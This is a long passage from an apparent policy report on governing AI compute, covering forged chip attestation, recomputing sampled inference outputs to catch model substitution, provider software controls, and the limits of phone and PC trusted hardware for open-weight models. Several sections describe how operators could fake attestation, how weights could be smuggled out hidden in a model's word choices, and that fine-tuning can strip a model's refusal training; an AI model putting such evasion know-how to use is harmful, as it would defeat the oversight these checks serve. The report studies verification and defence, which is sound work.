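Faking an attestation report about an Nvidia GPU requires either Nvidia's help or an attack on the hardware. Researchers have shown that the attack can be cheap, but a cloud company would still have to carry it out, and a whistleblower or inspector might discover it. A company that makes its own chips could fake reports about them more easily, because it controls the certificates that identify genuine chips. It could issue a certificate for a key held by an ordinary computer. Without anyone opening a server, that computer could then produce validly signed reports about a TPU that does not exist or is doing something else.

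There is no evidence that Google, Amazon or Apple has done this. Customers have good reason to believe they would not, because exposure would harm these companies far more than reading a few users' requests could benefit them. But a company has a stronger incentive to deceive if its permission to release a model worth billions of dollars depends on a report. A rival government has even less reason to rely on the signature, since it may suspect that the company's own government ordered the deception.

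The private services are also a poor source of evidence about how people use the model. They are designed to show a user which software handles a request while hiding the request from everyone else, and the better they do this, the less a regulator can learn.

### Open designs and outside inspection

Publishing the design of the root of trust helps with part of this problem. Independent experts could check Caliptra for mistakes and back doors without permission, which they can't do to the same extent with Titan or Nitro. But they would then have to establish that a finished chip matches the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. An open design also would not reveal whether the operator was running a chip that matches it in one server and issuing a false certificate for another server.

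Inspectors could do more about the certificates. Apple's outside observer is a start, although Apple chose the observer. In a stricter version, an inspector would watch the factory create each chip's key and would then countersign the chip's certificate, and a verifier would reject any chip without both signatures. A public log of certificates would make extra certificates easier to notice, especially if the total had to match the number of chips TSMC delivered. Inspectors would still need occasional access to the data centers, because a genuine key offers little assurance if the operator can physically attack the server that relies on it.

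Inspecting the machines would be a lot of work, but it would be easier because a few companies own most of them and keep them in large data centers. Sales to outside customers make inspection harder each year, since inspectors would have to follow Google's TPUs to Meta, Oracle and eventually many smaller buyers.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

An inspector can also run the same model on other hardware to check an operator's claim that it produced a particular answer. The inspector can then see whether the answer fits without having to trust the operator's chips or certificates.

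Checking an answer takes much less time than producing it, because the inspector already has all the tokens and can process them together, as in prefill. The main difficulty is distinguishing cheating from the small rounding differences between honest runs.

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) has the operator save a compact fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer as the model generates text. The inspector recomputes those values and accepts small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that a check of internal values does not cover the operator's random choices among likely tokens. Its method fixes the random numbers in advance so that the inspector can predict nearly every token. One version compares only the tokens, and the other also compares compressed internal values.

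| Method | What the operator must keep | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | Caught every tested change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms |
| DiFR, tokens only | The answer and the random seed | Near-perfect detection of a model compressed to 4 bits, from 300 tokens |
| DiFR, internal values | A fingerprint of the internal values | The same, from 2 tokens |

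"Near-perfect" here means an AUC above 0.999, so a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9 percent of the time. AUC is different from the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold the inspector chooses.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) applies this kind of check to theft. An attacker who has taken over a server could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in the model's choice of words. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what was otherwise possible, which would make the theft take over 200 times as long. A million honest items would still produce about 100 false alarms, so an inspector should treat an alarm as a reason to check further.

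A small random sample is enough to catch frequent cheating. If 1 percent of an operator's declared answers came from a different model, an inspector who checked 500 answers would have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one of those. If only one answer in 100,000 came from a different model, the chance would be about 0.5 percent. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing a rule about which model a service normally runs than a rule against rare, very harmful answers.

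The method has practical limits on these fleets. The published tests used GPUs, so an inspector who wanted to check a TPU's work on Nvidia hardware would first have to measure how much honest results differ between the two. The inspector also needs the model's weights. Google and Anthropic keep theirs secret, so the check would have to run on a computing cluster that both sides trust. The operator must store the prompts and answers as well. Apple's service deletes them by design, so it could not offer this evidence without weakening its promise to users.

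Recomputation also covers only the work that an operator declares, so an operator could answer every declared request honestly while using other chips for undeclared work. The inspector would still need a count of the chips and some record of how they were used over time, which would require registers, power meters and physical inspection.

### Controls in the provider's software

Many controls on inference don't involve the chip. Ansari's September 2026 survey examined 20 of them, using public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about use, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen use technology already in production, two need further engineering, two need research, and one is speculative.

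The total of 15 measures the technology, not how well the controls would work under a regulation. It may also be slightly too high. A second rater independently graded seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Those two, signing an AI agent's tool calls and monitoring a model's written reasoning, are both among the 15.

Ansari also rated each control against people in different positions and with different resources. These are the numbers rated adequate, out of 20:

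| Resources | Against a user of the service | Against the operator of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

The controls work best against users because providers built them to limit what users can do. They work less well against the operator, who runs the counting and filtering software. Against a state that operates its own service, Ansari rates 17 of the controls inadequate and three partly effective (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits).

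The case for rate limits is weak. A state with enough of its own chips could reach a large scale without going through a commercial platform, though Ansari argues that a state would still have to use one.

The ratings for attestation and signed tool calls also assume that the operator does not hold the signing keys. Ansari rates both as adequate against an operator with medium resources, but only partly effective against a state, because a state might compromise the vendor's keys. Google could misuse its own keys without compromising anything. The state-level rating is therefore safer to use for a company that designs its own chips and serves its own models.

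Another group can defeat some of the software controls by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. This can remove an output filter built into the model's behavior. Account limits, suspensions and filters that run separately from the model can still work after fine-tuning, as long as the provider still hosts the model.

### When software can replace controls on the chip

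Twelve of the 20 software controls have a counterpart in Ansari's earlier survey of hardware. For nine of them, the software and hardware versions do much the same job. For example, a provider can count tokens instead of relying on a cloud company's records of chip use, or suspend an account instead of switching off a chip. A regulator could choose whichever version is easier to introduce, which at present is usually the software.

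Ansari argues that controlling only the training or only the use of a model is safe only if the activity the regulator cares about happens mainly at that stage. A check on training runs won't detect a customer who uses a finished model to write malicious code, and a filter on answers won't detect a developer who is secretly training a more dangerous model.

The other condition is that developers cannot easily substitute training and inference for each other. If they can, a developer can get around a limit on training by using more inference, or around a limit on inference by fine-tuning the model more so that it needs less computation per answer. Ord's examples suggest this condition already fails for some tasks, in which case a regulator would need controls at both stages.

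Three of the software controls depend on hardware and become more important in that situation. The first monitors which data centers serve a request, the second restricts a service to certain countries, and the third attaches a certificate to each answer showing which model produced it. Providers already let customers choose a region, but Ansari notes that their records show where they routed a request, not where the chip that answered it was. Proving the chip's location would require a location check on the chip itself, and the certificates would require secure hardware that nobody has built yet.

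Ansari considers the provider's honesty only in the separate ratings of attackers, but it should be a third condition. A token count can replace a meter on the chip only if the company reporting the count has no reason to falsify it or someone else can check it. A regulator in the company's own country can often ensure this with audits, penalties and whistleblower protections. Foreign governments usually can't, which gives them the strongest case for controls on the chip but also the least reason to trust a chip that the operator made.

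## Open-weight models on PCs, workstations and phones

A provider's software controls work only when the provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine without an account, token metering or an outside filter. The main limit is the machine's memory, which determines how large a model it can hold and how fast the model runs.

### How much memory a model needs

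The memory needed for a model's weights follows a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Storing the parameters with fewer bits is called quantization. People who run models at home often use about 4 bits, because going much lower makes the answers noticeably worse.

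The device also needs memory for the conversation and other software. Epoch AI calculated the memory use for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes and other software about 2, which leaves just under 15 for the weights. In practice, a 4-bit model needs about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the card can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters.

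The table applies the same method to other devices, assuming a phone has 5 gigabytes free for weights, a laptop has 20 and a DGX Spark has 108. The DGX Spark is a desktop AI computer that Nvidia launched in 2025 for about $4,000. The last column gives an upper limit for one user, set by memory bandwidth.

| Device | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Largest model at about 4 bits | Most tokens per second with that model |
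|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 | 75 | 9 billion | 15 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 | 1,008 | 27 billion | 69 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 | 1,792 | 40 billion | 83 |
| Laptop with shared memory | 32 | 120 | 37 billion | 6 |
| DGX Spark | 128 | 273 | 200 billion | 2.5 |

In the laptop and the DGX Spark, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory. This is a cheap way to hold a large model, but the memory is much slower than a gaming card's. A DGX Spark has more memory than an H100 but reads it at about one-twelfth the speed.

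A mixture-of-experts model suits these machines better. It divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The device must still store every parameter, because the next token may need different experts, but it reads far fewer parameters for each one. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. It runs in 22 gigabytes of shared memory, according to Neoteric (2026). The laptop in the table could generate up to about 74 tokens per second with it, compared with 6 for an ordinary model of similar size.

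Measured speeds show the same pattern. In early tests, a DGX Spark generated about 3 tokens per second with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. It generated roughly 40 to 50 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token.

Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would more than double the memory needed to store the conversation. An RTX 5090 would then have room for a model with about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, although some newer designs store conversations more compactly.

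The largest open-weight models don't fit on any of these devices. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison, so its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits. Holding them in memory would take at least 11 DGX Sparks or 18 H100s. Most people who use Kimi K3 will need to run it on someone else's servers, even though anyone can download it.

### How far behind the models are

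The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Models small enough to run on one device are further behind, and news reports often confuse the two gaps.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

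Three months is near the low end of the estimates. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Public tests may therefore make open-weight models look better than they are.

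The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found the model about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks against simulated networks without active defenders. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

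The main estimate for models that fit on one gaming graphics card is older, from August 2025, when Epoch AI compared them with the best models of any kind on four measures. They lagged by an average of 6.3 months on a general index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in users' preferences. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

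Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research through October 2026, contains no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The group's general capability scores allow a rough check of the 2025 estimate. A hosted Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for an RTX 5090, scored 144.9 in February 2026. The best closed model had reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, about 11 months earlier. The uncertainty in the Qwen score could change this gap by several months in either direction, but the result is consistent with the 2025 estimate.

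Models that run on phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz found that one of them, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on one coding test 23 months after GPT-4o came out, though a single test is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable overall.

| Models | Hardware needed | Estimated lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general ability (Raschka) | Usually servers | About 3 months |
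| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity (Barry) | Usually servers | 6 to 7 months |
| Best model for one gaming card (Epoch AI, 2025) | One PC | 6 to 12 months |
| A phone model on one coding test (Tunguz) | One phone | 23 months |

The lag for a gaming card could be longer for difficult, extended work. The AI developer Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called this conservative, according to AI Engineer (2026). In the UK institute's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. If Osman is right, a single gaming card will run a model with those skills about two years after closed models had them.

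### Harms far below any compute threshold

Even a model that trails the frontier by a year or two can do damage. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much computing power four kinds of harmful campaign would need if the attacker used only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at RAND, based their sizes on real events where possible:

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated size |
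|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Disinformation | Automated accounts posting about the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 accounts in two weeks |
| Fake nude images for extortion | The DeepNude app of 2019 | About 100,000 images |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams reported by Americans | A live conversation, with each reply ready in one to two seconds |

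Puri measured how much computation an Nvidia V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, needed to generate text, images and speech. Puri simulated thousands of variations, but these couldn't account for every unknown, so Puri also multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for tasks such as researching the victims. Ten V100s would still provide more computing power than the upper estimate for every campaign. Someone could buy them secondhand for thousands of dollars, and US export controls do not cover them.

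If each post in the disinformation campaign is 75 tokens long, the 65,000 posts total about 4.9 million tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations to write them. At the rate used in the earlier training example, one H100-class chip could do this in under three minutes. The phone in the table could do it in about three days if it ran at its maximum speed without overheating.

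Puri concluded that regulators would disrupt a great deal of ordinary work if they lowered compute thresholds far enough to catch such campaigns. A threshold low enough to catch the disinformation campaign would also catch predicting the structures of 559 proteins, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, and training a system that recommends advertisements, which takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹.

Puri's claim that all five ordinary workloads take more operations than every campaign looks too strong. By Puri's figures, a day of transcribing calls at a small call center takes at most 10¹⁴ operations, and a day of screening a company's email takes at most 10¹⁵. Both are far less than the disinformation campaign needs. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these two workloads, because the larger ones are common enough to make such a low threshold unworkable.

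A more important uncertainty is whether small models are good enough to make these campaigns succeed. Puri acknowledges that this is unproven, but cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The simulations also leave out work that doesn't need AI. A disinformation campaign needs thousands of accounts that a social network hasn't blocked, and those may be harder to get than the text.

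### One copy or thousands

Whether a control on chips can help depends largely on how much computation the harm requires. One running copy of a model is enough to write convincing phishing emails, imitate a voice or explain how to make a weapon. An attacker can also reuse a successful result without further computation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 is not a phone model, but an attacker can use one working program against many victims.

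Other harms need many copies of a model, very long reasoning or extensive training. The table gives rough requirements, based on the H100-class chip from the earlier examples and, for the long answer, a DGX Spark running gpt-oss-120b at 50 tokens per second.

| Task | Hardware and time |
|---|---|
| Write 65,000 short posts with a 7-billion-parameter model | One phone for about three days |
| Write one answer with 10 million tokens of reasoning | One DGX Spark for about two days |
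| Read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people with a 70-billion-parameter model | About 400 H100-class chips, running continuously |
| Train a model with 10²⁴ operations | About 320 H100-class chips for 90 days, or one for 79 years |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | About 32,000 H100-class chips for 90 days |

Long reasoning falls between the two groups. A patient user could generate 10 million tokens at home. The UK institute's tests allowed up to 100 million tokens for each network attack, and a DGX Spark would need about 23 days to generate that many. The actual time would be shorter because much of the total would be text the model reads, which is faster. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, or needs an answer before a security fix arrives, still needs many chips.

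The amount of computation needed for further training also varies. AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. This takes little computation, so it is among the harms that one machine can cause. Teaching a model substantial new abilities can require a cluster.

The surveillance example shows that a dangerous use may need far fewer chips than a frontier training run. A government or company could hide 400 chips much more easily than 32,000. It could also use gaming cards, but would need about 1,200 RTX 4090s to match the arithmetic speed of 400 H100s. At 450 watts each, those cards would draw more than half a megawatt, which an electricity company would notice. Because separate copies of a model barely need to communicate, someone who had hacked thousands of home computers could spread the work among them instead of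 buying chips.

### The argument that hardware controls are obsolete

Some researchers conclude that controls on chips no longer make sense. Ansari cites an argument that efficient open-weight models make chip-based control points partly obsolete. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that powerful small models would undermine compute thresholds and be easier to hide from governments. The full argument has four premises:

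1. Developers release the weights of highly capable models within months of the frontier, and nobody can recall them.
2. Models of a given ability soon become small enough for a PC or phone.
3. One or a few such devices are enough to cause the harms that matter most.
4. Regulators cannot put effective controls on those devices.

Releasing a model's weights makes some harms permanent, but the companies that release leading models still need large clusters to train them. Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. About 1,900 H100-class chips could do that in 90 days. A government could in principle monitor a cluster of that size and require safety tests before release. But the training run was below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the EU rule would not automatically apply.

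The evidence that models are shrinking is strong. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. But the models on people's devices still lag behind the frontier, which keeps advancing. Data centers will remain important if the greatest danger comes from the newest abilities, but if an older ability is already dangerous enough, the existence of better models elsewhere doesn't reduce the risk from models on people's devices.

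That makes the third premise decisive, and it is true only of some harms. One device is enough for fraud, fake images and some kinds of dangerous advice, but not for mass surveillance, running large numbers of AI agents or training new frontier models. Puri accepts that limits on computing power can reduce harms that grow with scale, such as surveillance or swarms of drones, but points out that designing a deadly pathogen might require very little computing power.

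Supporters of hardware controls can therefore reply that the controls limit scale and give defenders time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare. They might find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. However, none of the lag estimates shows how much of this time results from chip restrictions. Four to seven months is also short for organizations that take years to replace old software.

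The argument for using controls to delay access is weaker when the controls need new chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Even at the fivefold rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost $40,000 in two years and about $64 in six. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls about sixfold a year. If that continued for three years, one H100-class chip could match today's 10²⁴-operation training run in about four months instead of 79 years. These trends may slow, but Ansari cites estimates that secure chips would take about five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Export controls and cloud monitoring can delay access now, but on-chip meters might arrive after ordinary PCs already have the ability they were meant to restrict.

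Chip controls are therefore a poor way to stop small-scale misuse of models that are already public, but they may still be useful against large clusters.

### Devices that people already own

A new requirement would also miss the devices already in use. Manufacturers sell roughly 1.2 billion smartphones and 250 million PCs a year. If people keep a phone for four years and a PC for five, about 4.8 billion phones and 1.25 billion PCs are in use. Most cannot run a large model, but if 1 percent of the PCs could hold a 27-billion-parameter model, that would be 12.5 million machines.

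If every new PC had to include a control from January 2030, then at that replacement rate 40 percent of PCs would have it after two years, and 750 million would not. Covering the rest would take three more years, even if people threw away every PC they replaced. Many would sell or keep their old PCs instead, and people who wanted to avoid the control would have the strongest reason to keep them. Hardware can also stay in use for longer than five years, as with the V100s in Puri's example, which were already almost nine years old.

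Data centers would switch to new chips much faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If that pace continued, chips made after a new rule took effect would account for about 60 percent of all AI computing capacity after one year and 84 percent after two. Old chips would still be a problem for a treaty that required finding every one of them, even as their share of the total shrank.

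Old consumer devices become more useful as models improve. The RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022. In June 2024, one of the best models it could hold, Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored 36 percent on a difficult science test in Epoch AI's data. A year later, an owner of the same card could download Magistral Small, a slightly smaller model from the French company Mistral that scored 64 percent.

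Any control on existing phones and PCs would have to use the security hardware they already contain. A software update could reach some of these devices, but it could not add missing circuits, and owners could refuse to install it, as with Nvidia's mining limiter. The Chip Security Act excludes consumer chips, so it would not require even new ones to have a location check.

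## Trusted hardware in phones and personal computers

Most phones and PCs already contain hardware that can protect keys, check startup software or sign an attestation report. If a government could use this hardware to control which AI models people run, it would not have to wait for them to replace their devices. Companies have widely deployed four such systems: the Trusted Platform Module and Intel's SGX in PCs, Google's attestation on Android phones, and Apple's Secure Enclave. These systems can help a remote server decide which devices to serve, but they do much less to control a model that runs entirely on the owner's device.

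### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component in a PC, either a separate chip or a protected part of the main processor. As the PC starts, it gives the TPM a hash of each piece of startup software. The TPM can sign the resulting record for a remote party, or release a stored key only if the record matches an expected value. The TPM itself does not block software, so a PC with an unexpected record can usually still start.

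The technology was controversial before most PCs had it. In the early 2000s, an industry group that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM promoted it as "trusted computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge and a prominent critic, argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that it would transfer control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. He warned that film studios could send films only to approved players, word processors could lock documents so that rival programs could not open them, and courts could order software companies to delete files remotely. Senator Fritz Hollings introduced a bill to make such hardware mandatory in consumer electronics, but it failed.

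Supporters replied that trusted computing, like encryption, was a neutral tool that could protect people's own keys and files as well as a studio's films.

So far, the TPM's main uses have been closer to what its supporters described. Microsoft has required a current TPM in new PC models since 2016, and Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires one. Windows uses it mainly to protect disk-encryption keys and sign-in credentials. Employers can check a laptop's startup record before letting it onto their network. Some online games, such as Valorant, require a TPM on Windows 11. Many complaints about the Windows 11 requirement concerned waste, because it excluded older PCs that still worked.

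TPMs have also had security failures. In 2017, researchers found that some TPMs from one manufacturer generated keys that an attacker could work out from public information. Other researchers have read disk-encryption keys from the wires between a separate TPM and the processor.

A TPM would reveal little about AI use even if it never failed, because its startup record is the same whether the owner later opens a spreadsheet or a language model. Anderson noted that a PC in an unapproved state might still run ordinary programs and would lose access only to protected material. An open-weight model is an ordinary file, so the owner would still have access to it.

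### Intel SGX and Blu-ray discs

Intel added Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment, to its PC processors in 2015, according to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*. The best-known consumer use of SGX was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Playback software decrypted the films inside the trusted execution environment so that the PC's owner could not copy them.

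Researchers found many weaknesses in SGX. Most of the documented attacks used side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, *KeyDroid*, 2025). In 2018, one attack recovered the key that a PC used to sign attestation reports, so an attacker could forge such reports.

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors starting with the 11th generation, and confirmed that PCs with these processors cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. CyberLink, which makes the playback program PowerDVD, decided it was no longer feasible to support the discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. It advised customers who wanted to keep watching the discs to continue using seventh- to tenth-generation processors.

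SGX therefore lasted only five generations in consumer PCs. Intel kept it in server processors, where researchers have since attacked it with the cheap physical devices described earlier. A government that based a rule on a similar PC feature would depend on the chipmaker to keep including it. Removing the feature would also harm people who followed the rules. When Intel dropped SGX, customers with legitimate discs could no longer play them on new PCs, while anyone with an unprotected copy of the film could still watch it.

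### Android attestation and Play Integrity

Google has built the largest attestation system for phones made by many companies. According to Google (2019), manufacturers must install a Google-provided attestation key on every device that ships with Android 8.0 or later. Groups of phones share a key so that an app cannot use it to identify one person's phone. Newer phones can get their certificates from Google over the internet instead.

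Most developers who want attestation use Google's Play Integrity service. A typical check works as follows:

1. The app asks Google's software on the phone for a check and includes a value that ties the result to one request.
2. Google's software collects evidence about the app and the phone and sends it to Google's servers.
3. Google returns a signed and encrypted verdict. This can state whether the app is an unmodified copy from Google Play and whether the phone is a certified Android device.
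4. The app sends the verdict to its own server, which decides whether to provide the service.

The server has to make the decision, because an owner who controls the device can change a check that runs on the device. Some developers who used SafetyNet, Google's earlier service, made the mistake of running the check on the phone.

*AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 Android apps for code from either service. The apps were collected in April 2025, three months after Google shut SafetyNet down.

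| Type of app | Apps examined | Neither service | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Government | 814 | 87.2 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9 percent | 2.0 percent |

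The remaining apps contained only SafetyNet code. The study searched the apps for traces of code without running them, so some of the apps it counted may never perform a check. In about a third of the apps with Play Integrity code, the code appeared only in libraries written by other companies, so the app developers may not have chosen to include it.

Other studies also found little direct use of trusted hardware. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (Bove, 2023) found that only 6.7 percent of 170,550 Android apps called these features directly. Blessing and colleagues examined almost half a million apps and found that 56.3 percent of those that reported collecting sensitive data did not use the hardware. Apps requested attestation for about 1 percent of the keys they created in Android's key store.

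Many apps have no server to protect, so low use does not prove that attestation is ineffective. Elliott and Lynch (2025), two Google product managers, report in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that apps using Play Integrity features have 80 percent less unauthorized use on average than other apps. It is unclear how much of this difference the service caused, because companies that adopt it may also take other precautions. MacDonald and Herwig found that 94 percent of the apps that call Play Integrity use at least one other protection.

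Some manufacturers have let attestation keys leak. With a leaked key, someone can make a modified phone pass as a genuine one until Google revokes the key. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* cites community reports that keys traded openly often stop working within days or a couple of weeks. But revoking a shared key also makes the legitimate phones that use it fail attestation. Android's compatibility rules describe groups of 100,000 devices per key, so one leak could affect that many owners.

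Google's solution is to issue short-lived certificates over the internet, and Android 15 requires devices to support this. Google (2022) explained that it can then stop issuing certificates to phones whose software it knows is compromised. This makes leaks easier to contain, but the phone must contact Google regularly.

The strongest complaints come from makers of alternative operating systems. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system based on Android, says Play Integrity bars it despite its strong security (Android Authority, *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*, 2026). The project argues that such checks are really meant to exclude hardware and software that Google or Apple has not approved. In November, it also accused Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away from GrapheneOS (TechSpot, *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay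 away*, 2026).

Apps can use attestation without excluding alternative operating systems. GrapheneOS's *attestation compatibility guide* explains that developers can use Android's standard hardware attestation and add the signing keys of alternative systems they trust. According to Android Authority, some people at Google are open to certifying such systems but think the systems have too few users to justify the work.

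### Apple's Secure Enclave and locked startup

Apple controls the iPhone's processor, operating system and main app store. The Secure Enclave, a separate part of the processor, stores and uses keys without revealing them to the rest of the phone. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 96 percent of iPhones had a separate security processor of this kind in 2023, compared with 45 percent of Android devices.

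Like the H100, an iPhone starts from code fixed in the silicon and loads only signed startup software. Apple must also approve each iOS version for the individual phone before it can be installed. Apple normally stops approving old versions soon after it releases a new one, so owners can't easily go back to software with known flaws. Nvidia had no similar way to stop people from installing the driver it released by mistake in 2021.

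Even this system has failed repeatedly, as people have found ways to "jailbreak" iPhones, or remove Apple's restrictions. In 2019, a researcher revealed a flaw in the startup code of several generations of iPhone. Apple could not correct it on phones it had already sold because that code cannot be changed.

Apple's App Attest service lets a server confirm that a request came from a genuine copy of an app on a genuine Apple device. But *I-HITL* (2026) notes that it provides no evidence about the operating system, so a server cannot tell whether the phone is jailbroken. According to *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026), both App Attest and Play Integrity measure software when it loads but do not check it while it runs. An AI app could therefore pass the check and then load a different model.

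Apple's restrictions also apply mainly to code, while a model's weights are data. Apps from Apple's App Store, such as PocketPal AI, let people download open-weight models and run them on an iPhone. Apple approves the app but not each model.

Apple restricts Macs much less than iPhones, letting Mac owners install software from anywhere and even run another operating system. The Macs with the most memory are also far better suited to large models than any iPhone, so Apple's strictest controls apply to its less capable AI devices.

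Regulators have pushed Apple to loosen its control of the iPhone. Since 2024, a European Union competition law has required it to allow other app stores in the EU. A government that asked Apple to decide which AI models people could run would give it more of the control that competition authorities are trying to limit.

### What a server can refuse

A server can refuse a device based on its attestation, but the refusal matters only if the device's owner wants something from the server. For example, a bank can refuse to transfer money, a game company can keep a modified PC out of its matches, and an AI company can refuse to run its model for an altered app.

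Developers are already applying these checks to hosted AI. Sneddon (2026) reported in *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* that Mozilla has added Play Integrity code to Firefox for Android to control access to AI tools running on remote servers. The check helps Mozilla limit how much people use the tools. Someone with a modified phone may lose access to some AI features but can still use the browser. The check would not stop that person from running an open-weight model in another app.

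Elliott and Lynch list generating AI content as one of the actions a developer might require a check for. Apple is extending App Attest to Macs with macOS 27. One developer quoted in *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) plans to use it to protect an app's AI features.

These checks could also make a provider's ban more effective. Play Integrity has a trial feature that lets an app recognize a phone it has flagged, even after the owner resets it. Someone banned for misuse would then need another phone as well as another account. But a criminal with an ordinary, unmodified phone would still pass the checks. Many customers use hosted models from PCs or through their own programs, where a phone check may not apply.

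Google is testing a way to extend phone checks to websites. Its reCAPTCHA service, which distinguishes people from automated programs, can ask a user to scan a code with a compatible phone. Google says people can choose a visual or audio test instead. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, a post for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Doctorow (2026) objects that websites could use the phone check to block people with independent versions of Android.

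Supporters and critics are having a similar argument about the European Union's age-verification project, which requires keys stored in protected phone hardware. The hardware makes it harder to copy a proof of age, and users do not have to reveal their name or date of birth. Critics quoted by Tsai say the requirement makes the system depend on a few approved devices and companies. Holwerda (2026) argues in *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple* that essential online services should never require an iPhone or Google's version of Android.

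The harm from a refusal depends on how much people need the service. Losing access to a bank or government office is much more serious than losing an optional browser feature. Accepting any operating system that meets a published security standard would reduce the harm to competition while keeping most of the protection. If hosted AI becomes necessary for ordinary work, AI providers that use attestation should also accept any operating system that meets such a standard.

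### Encrypting a model for approved devices

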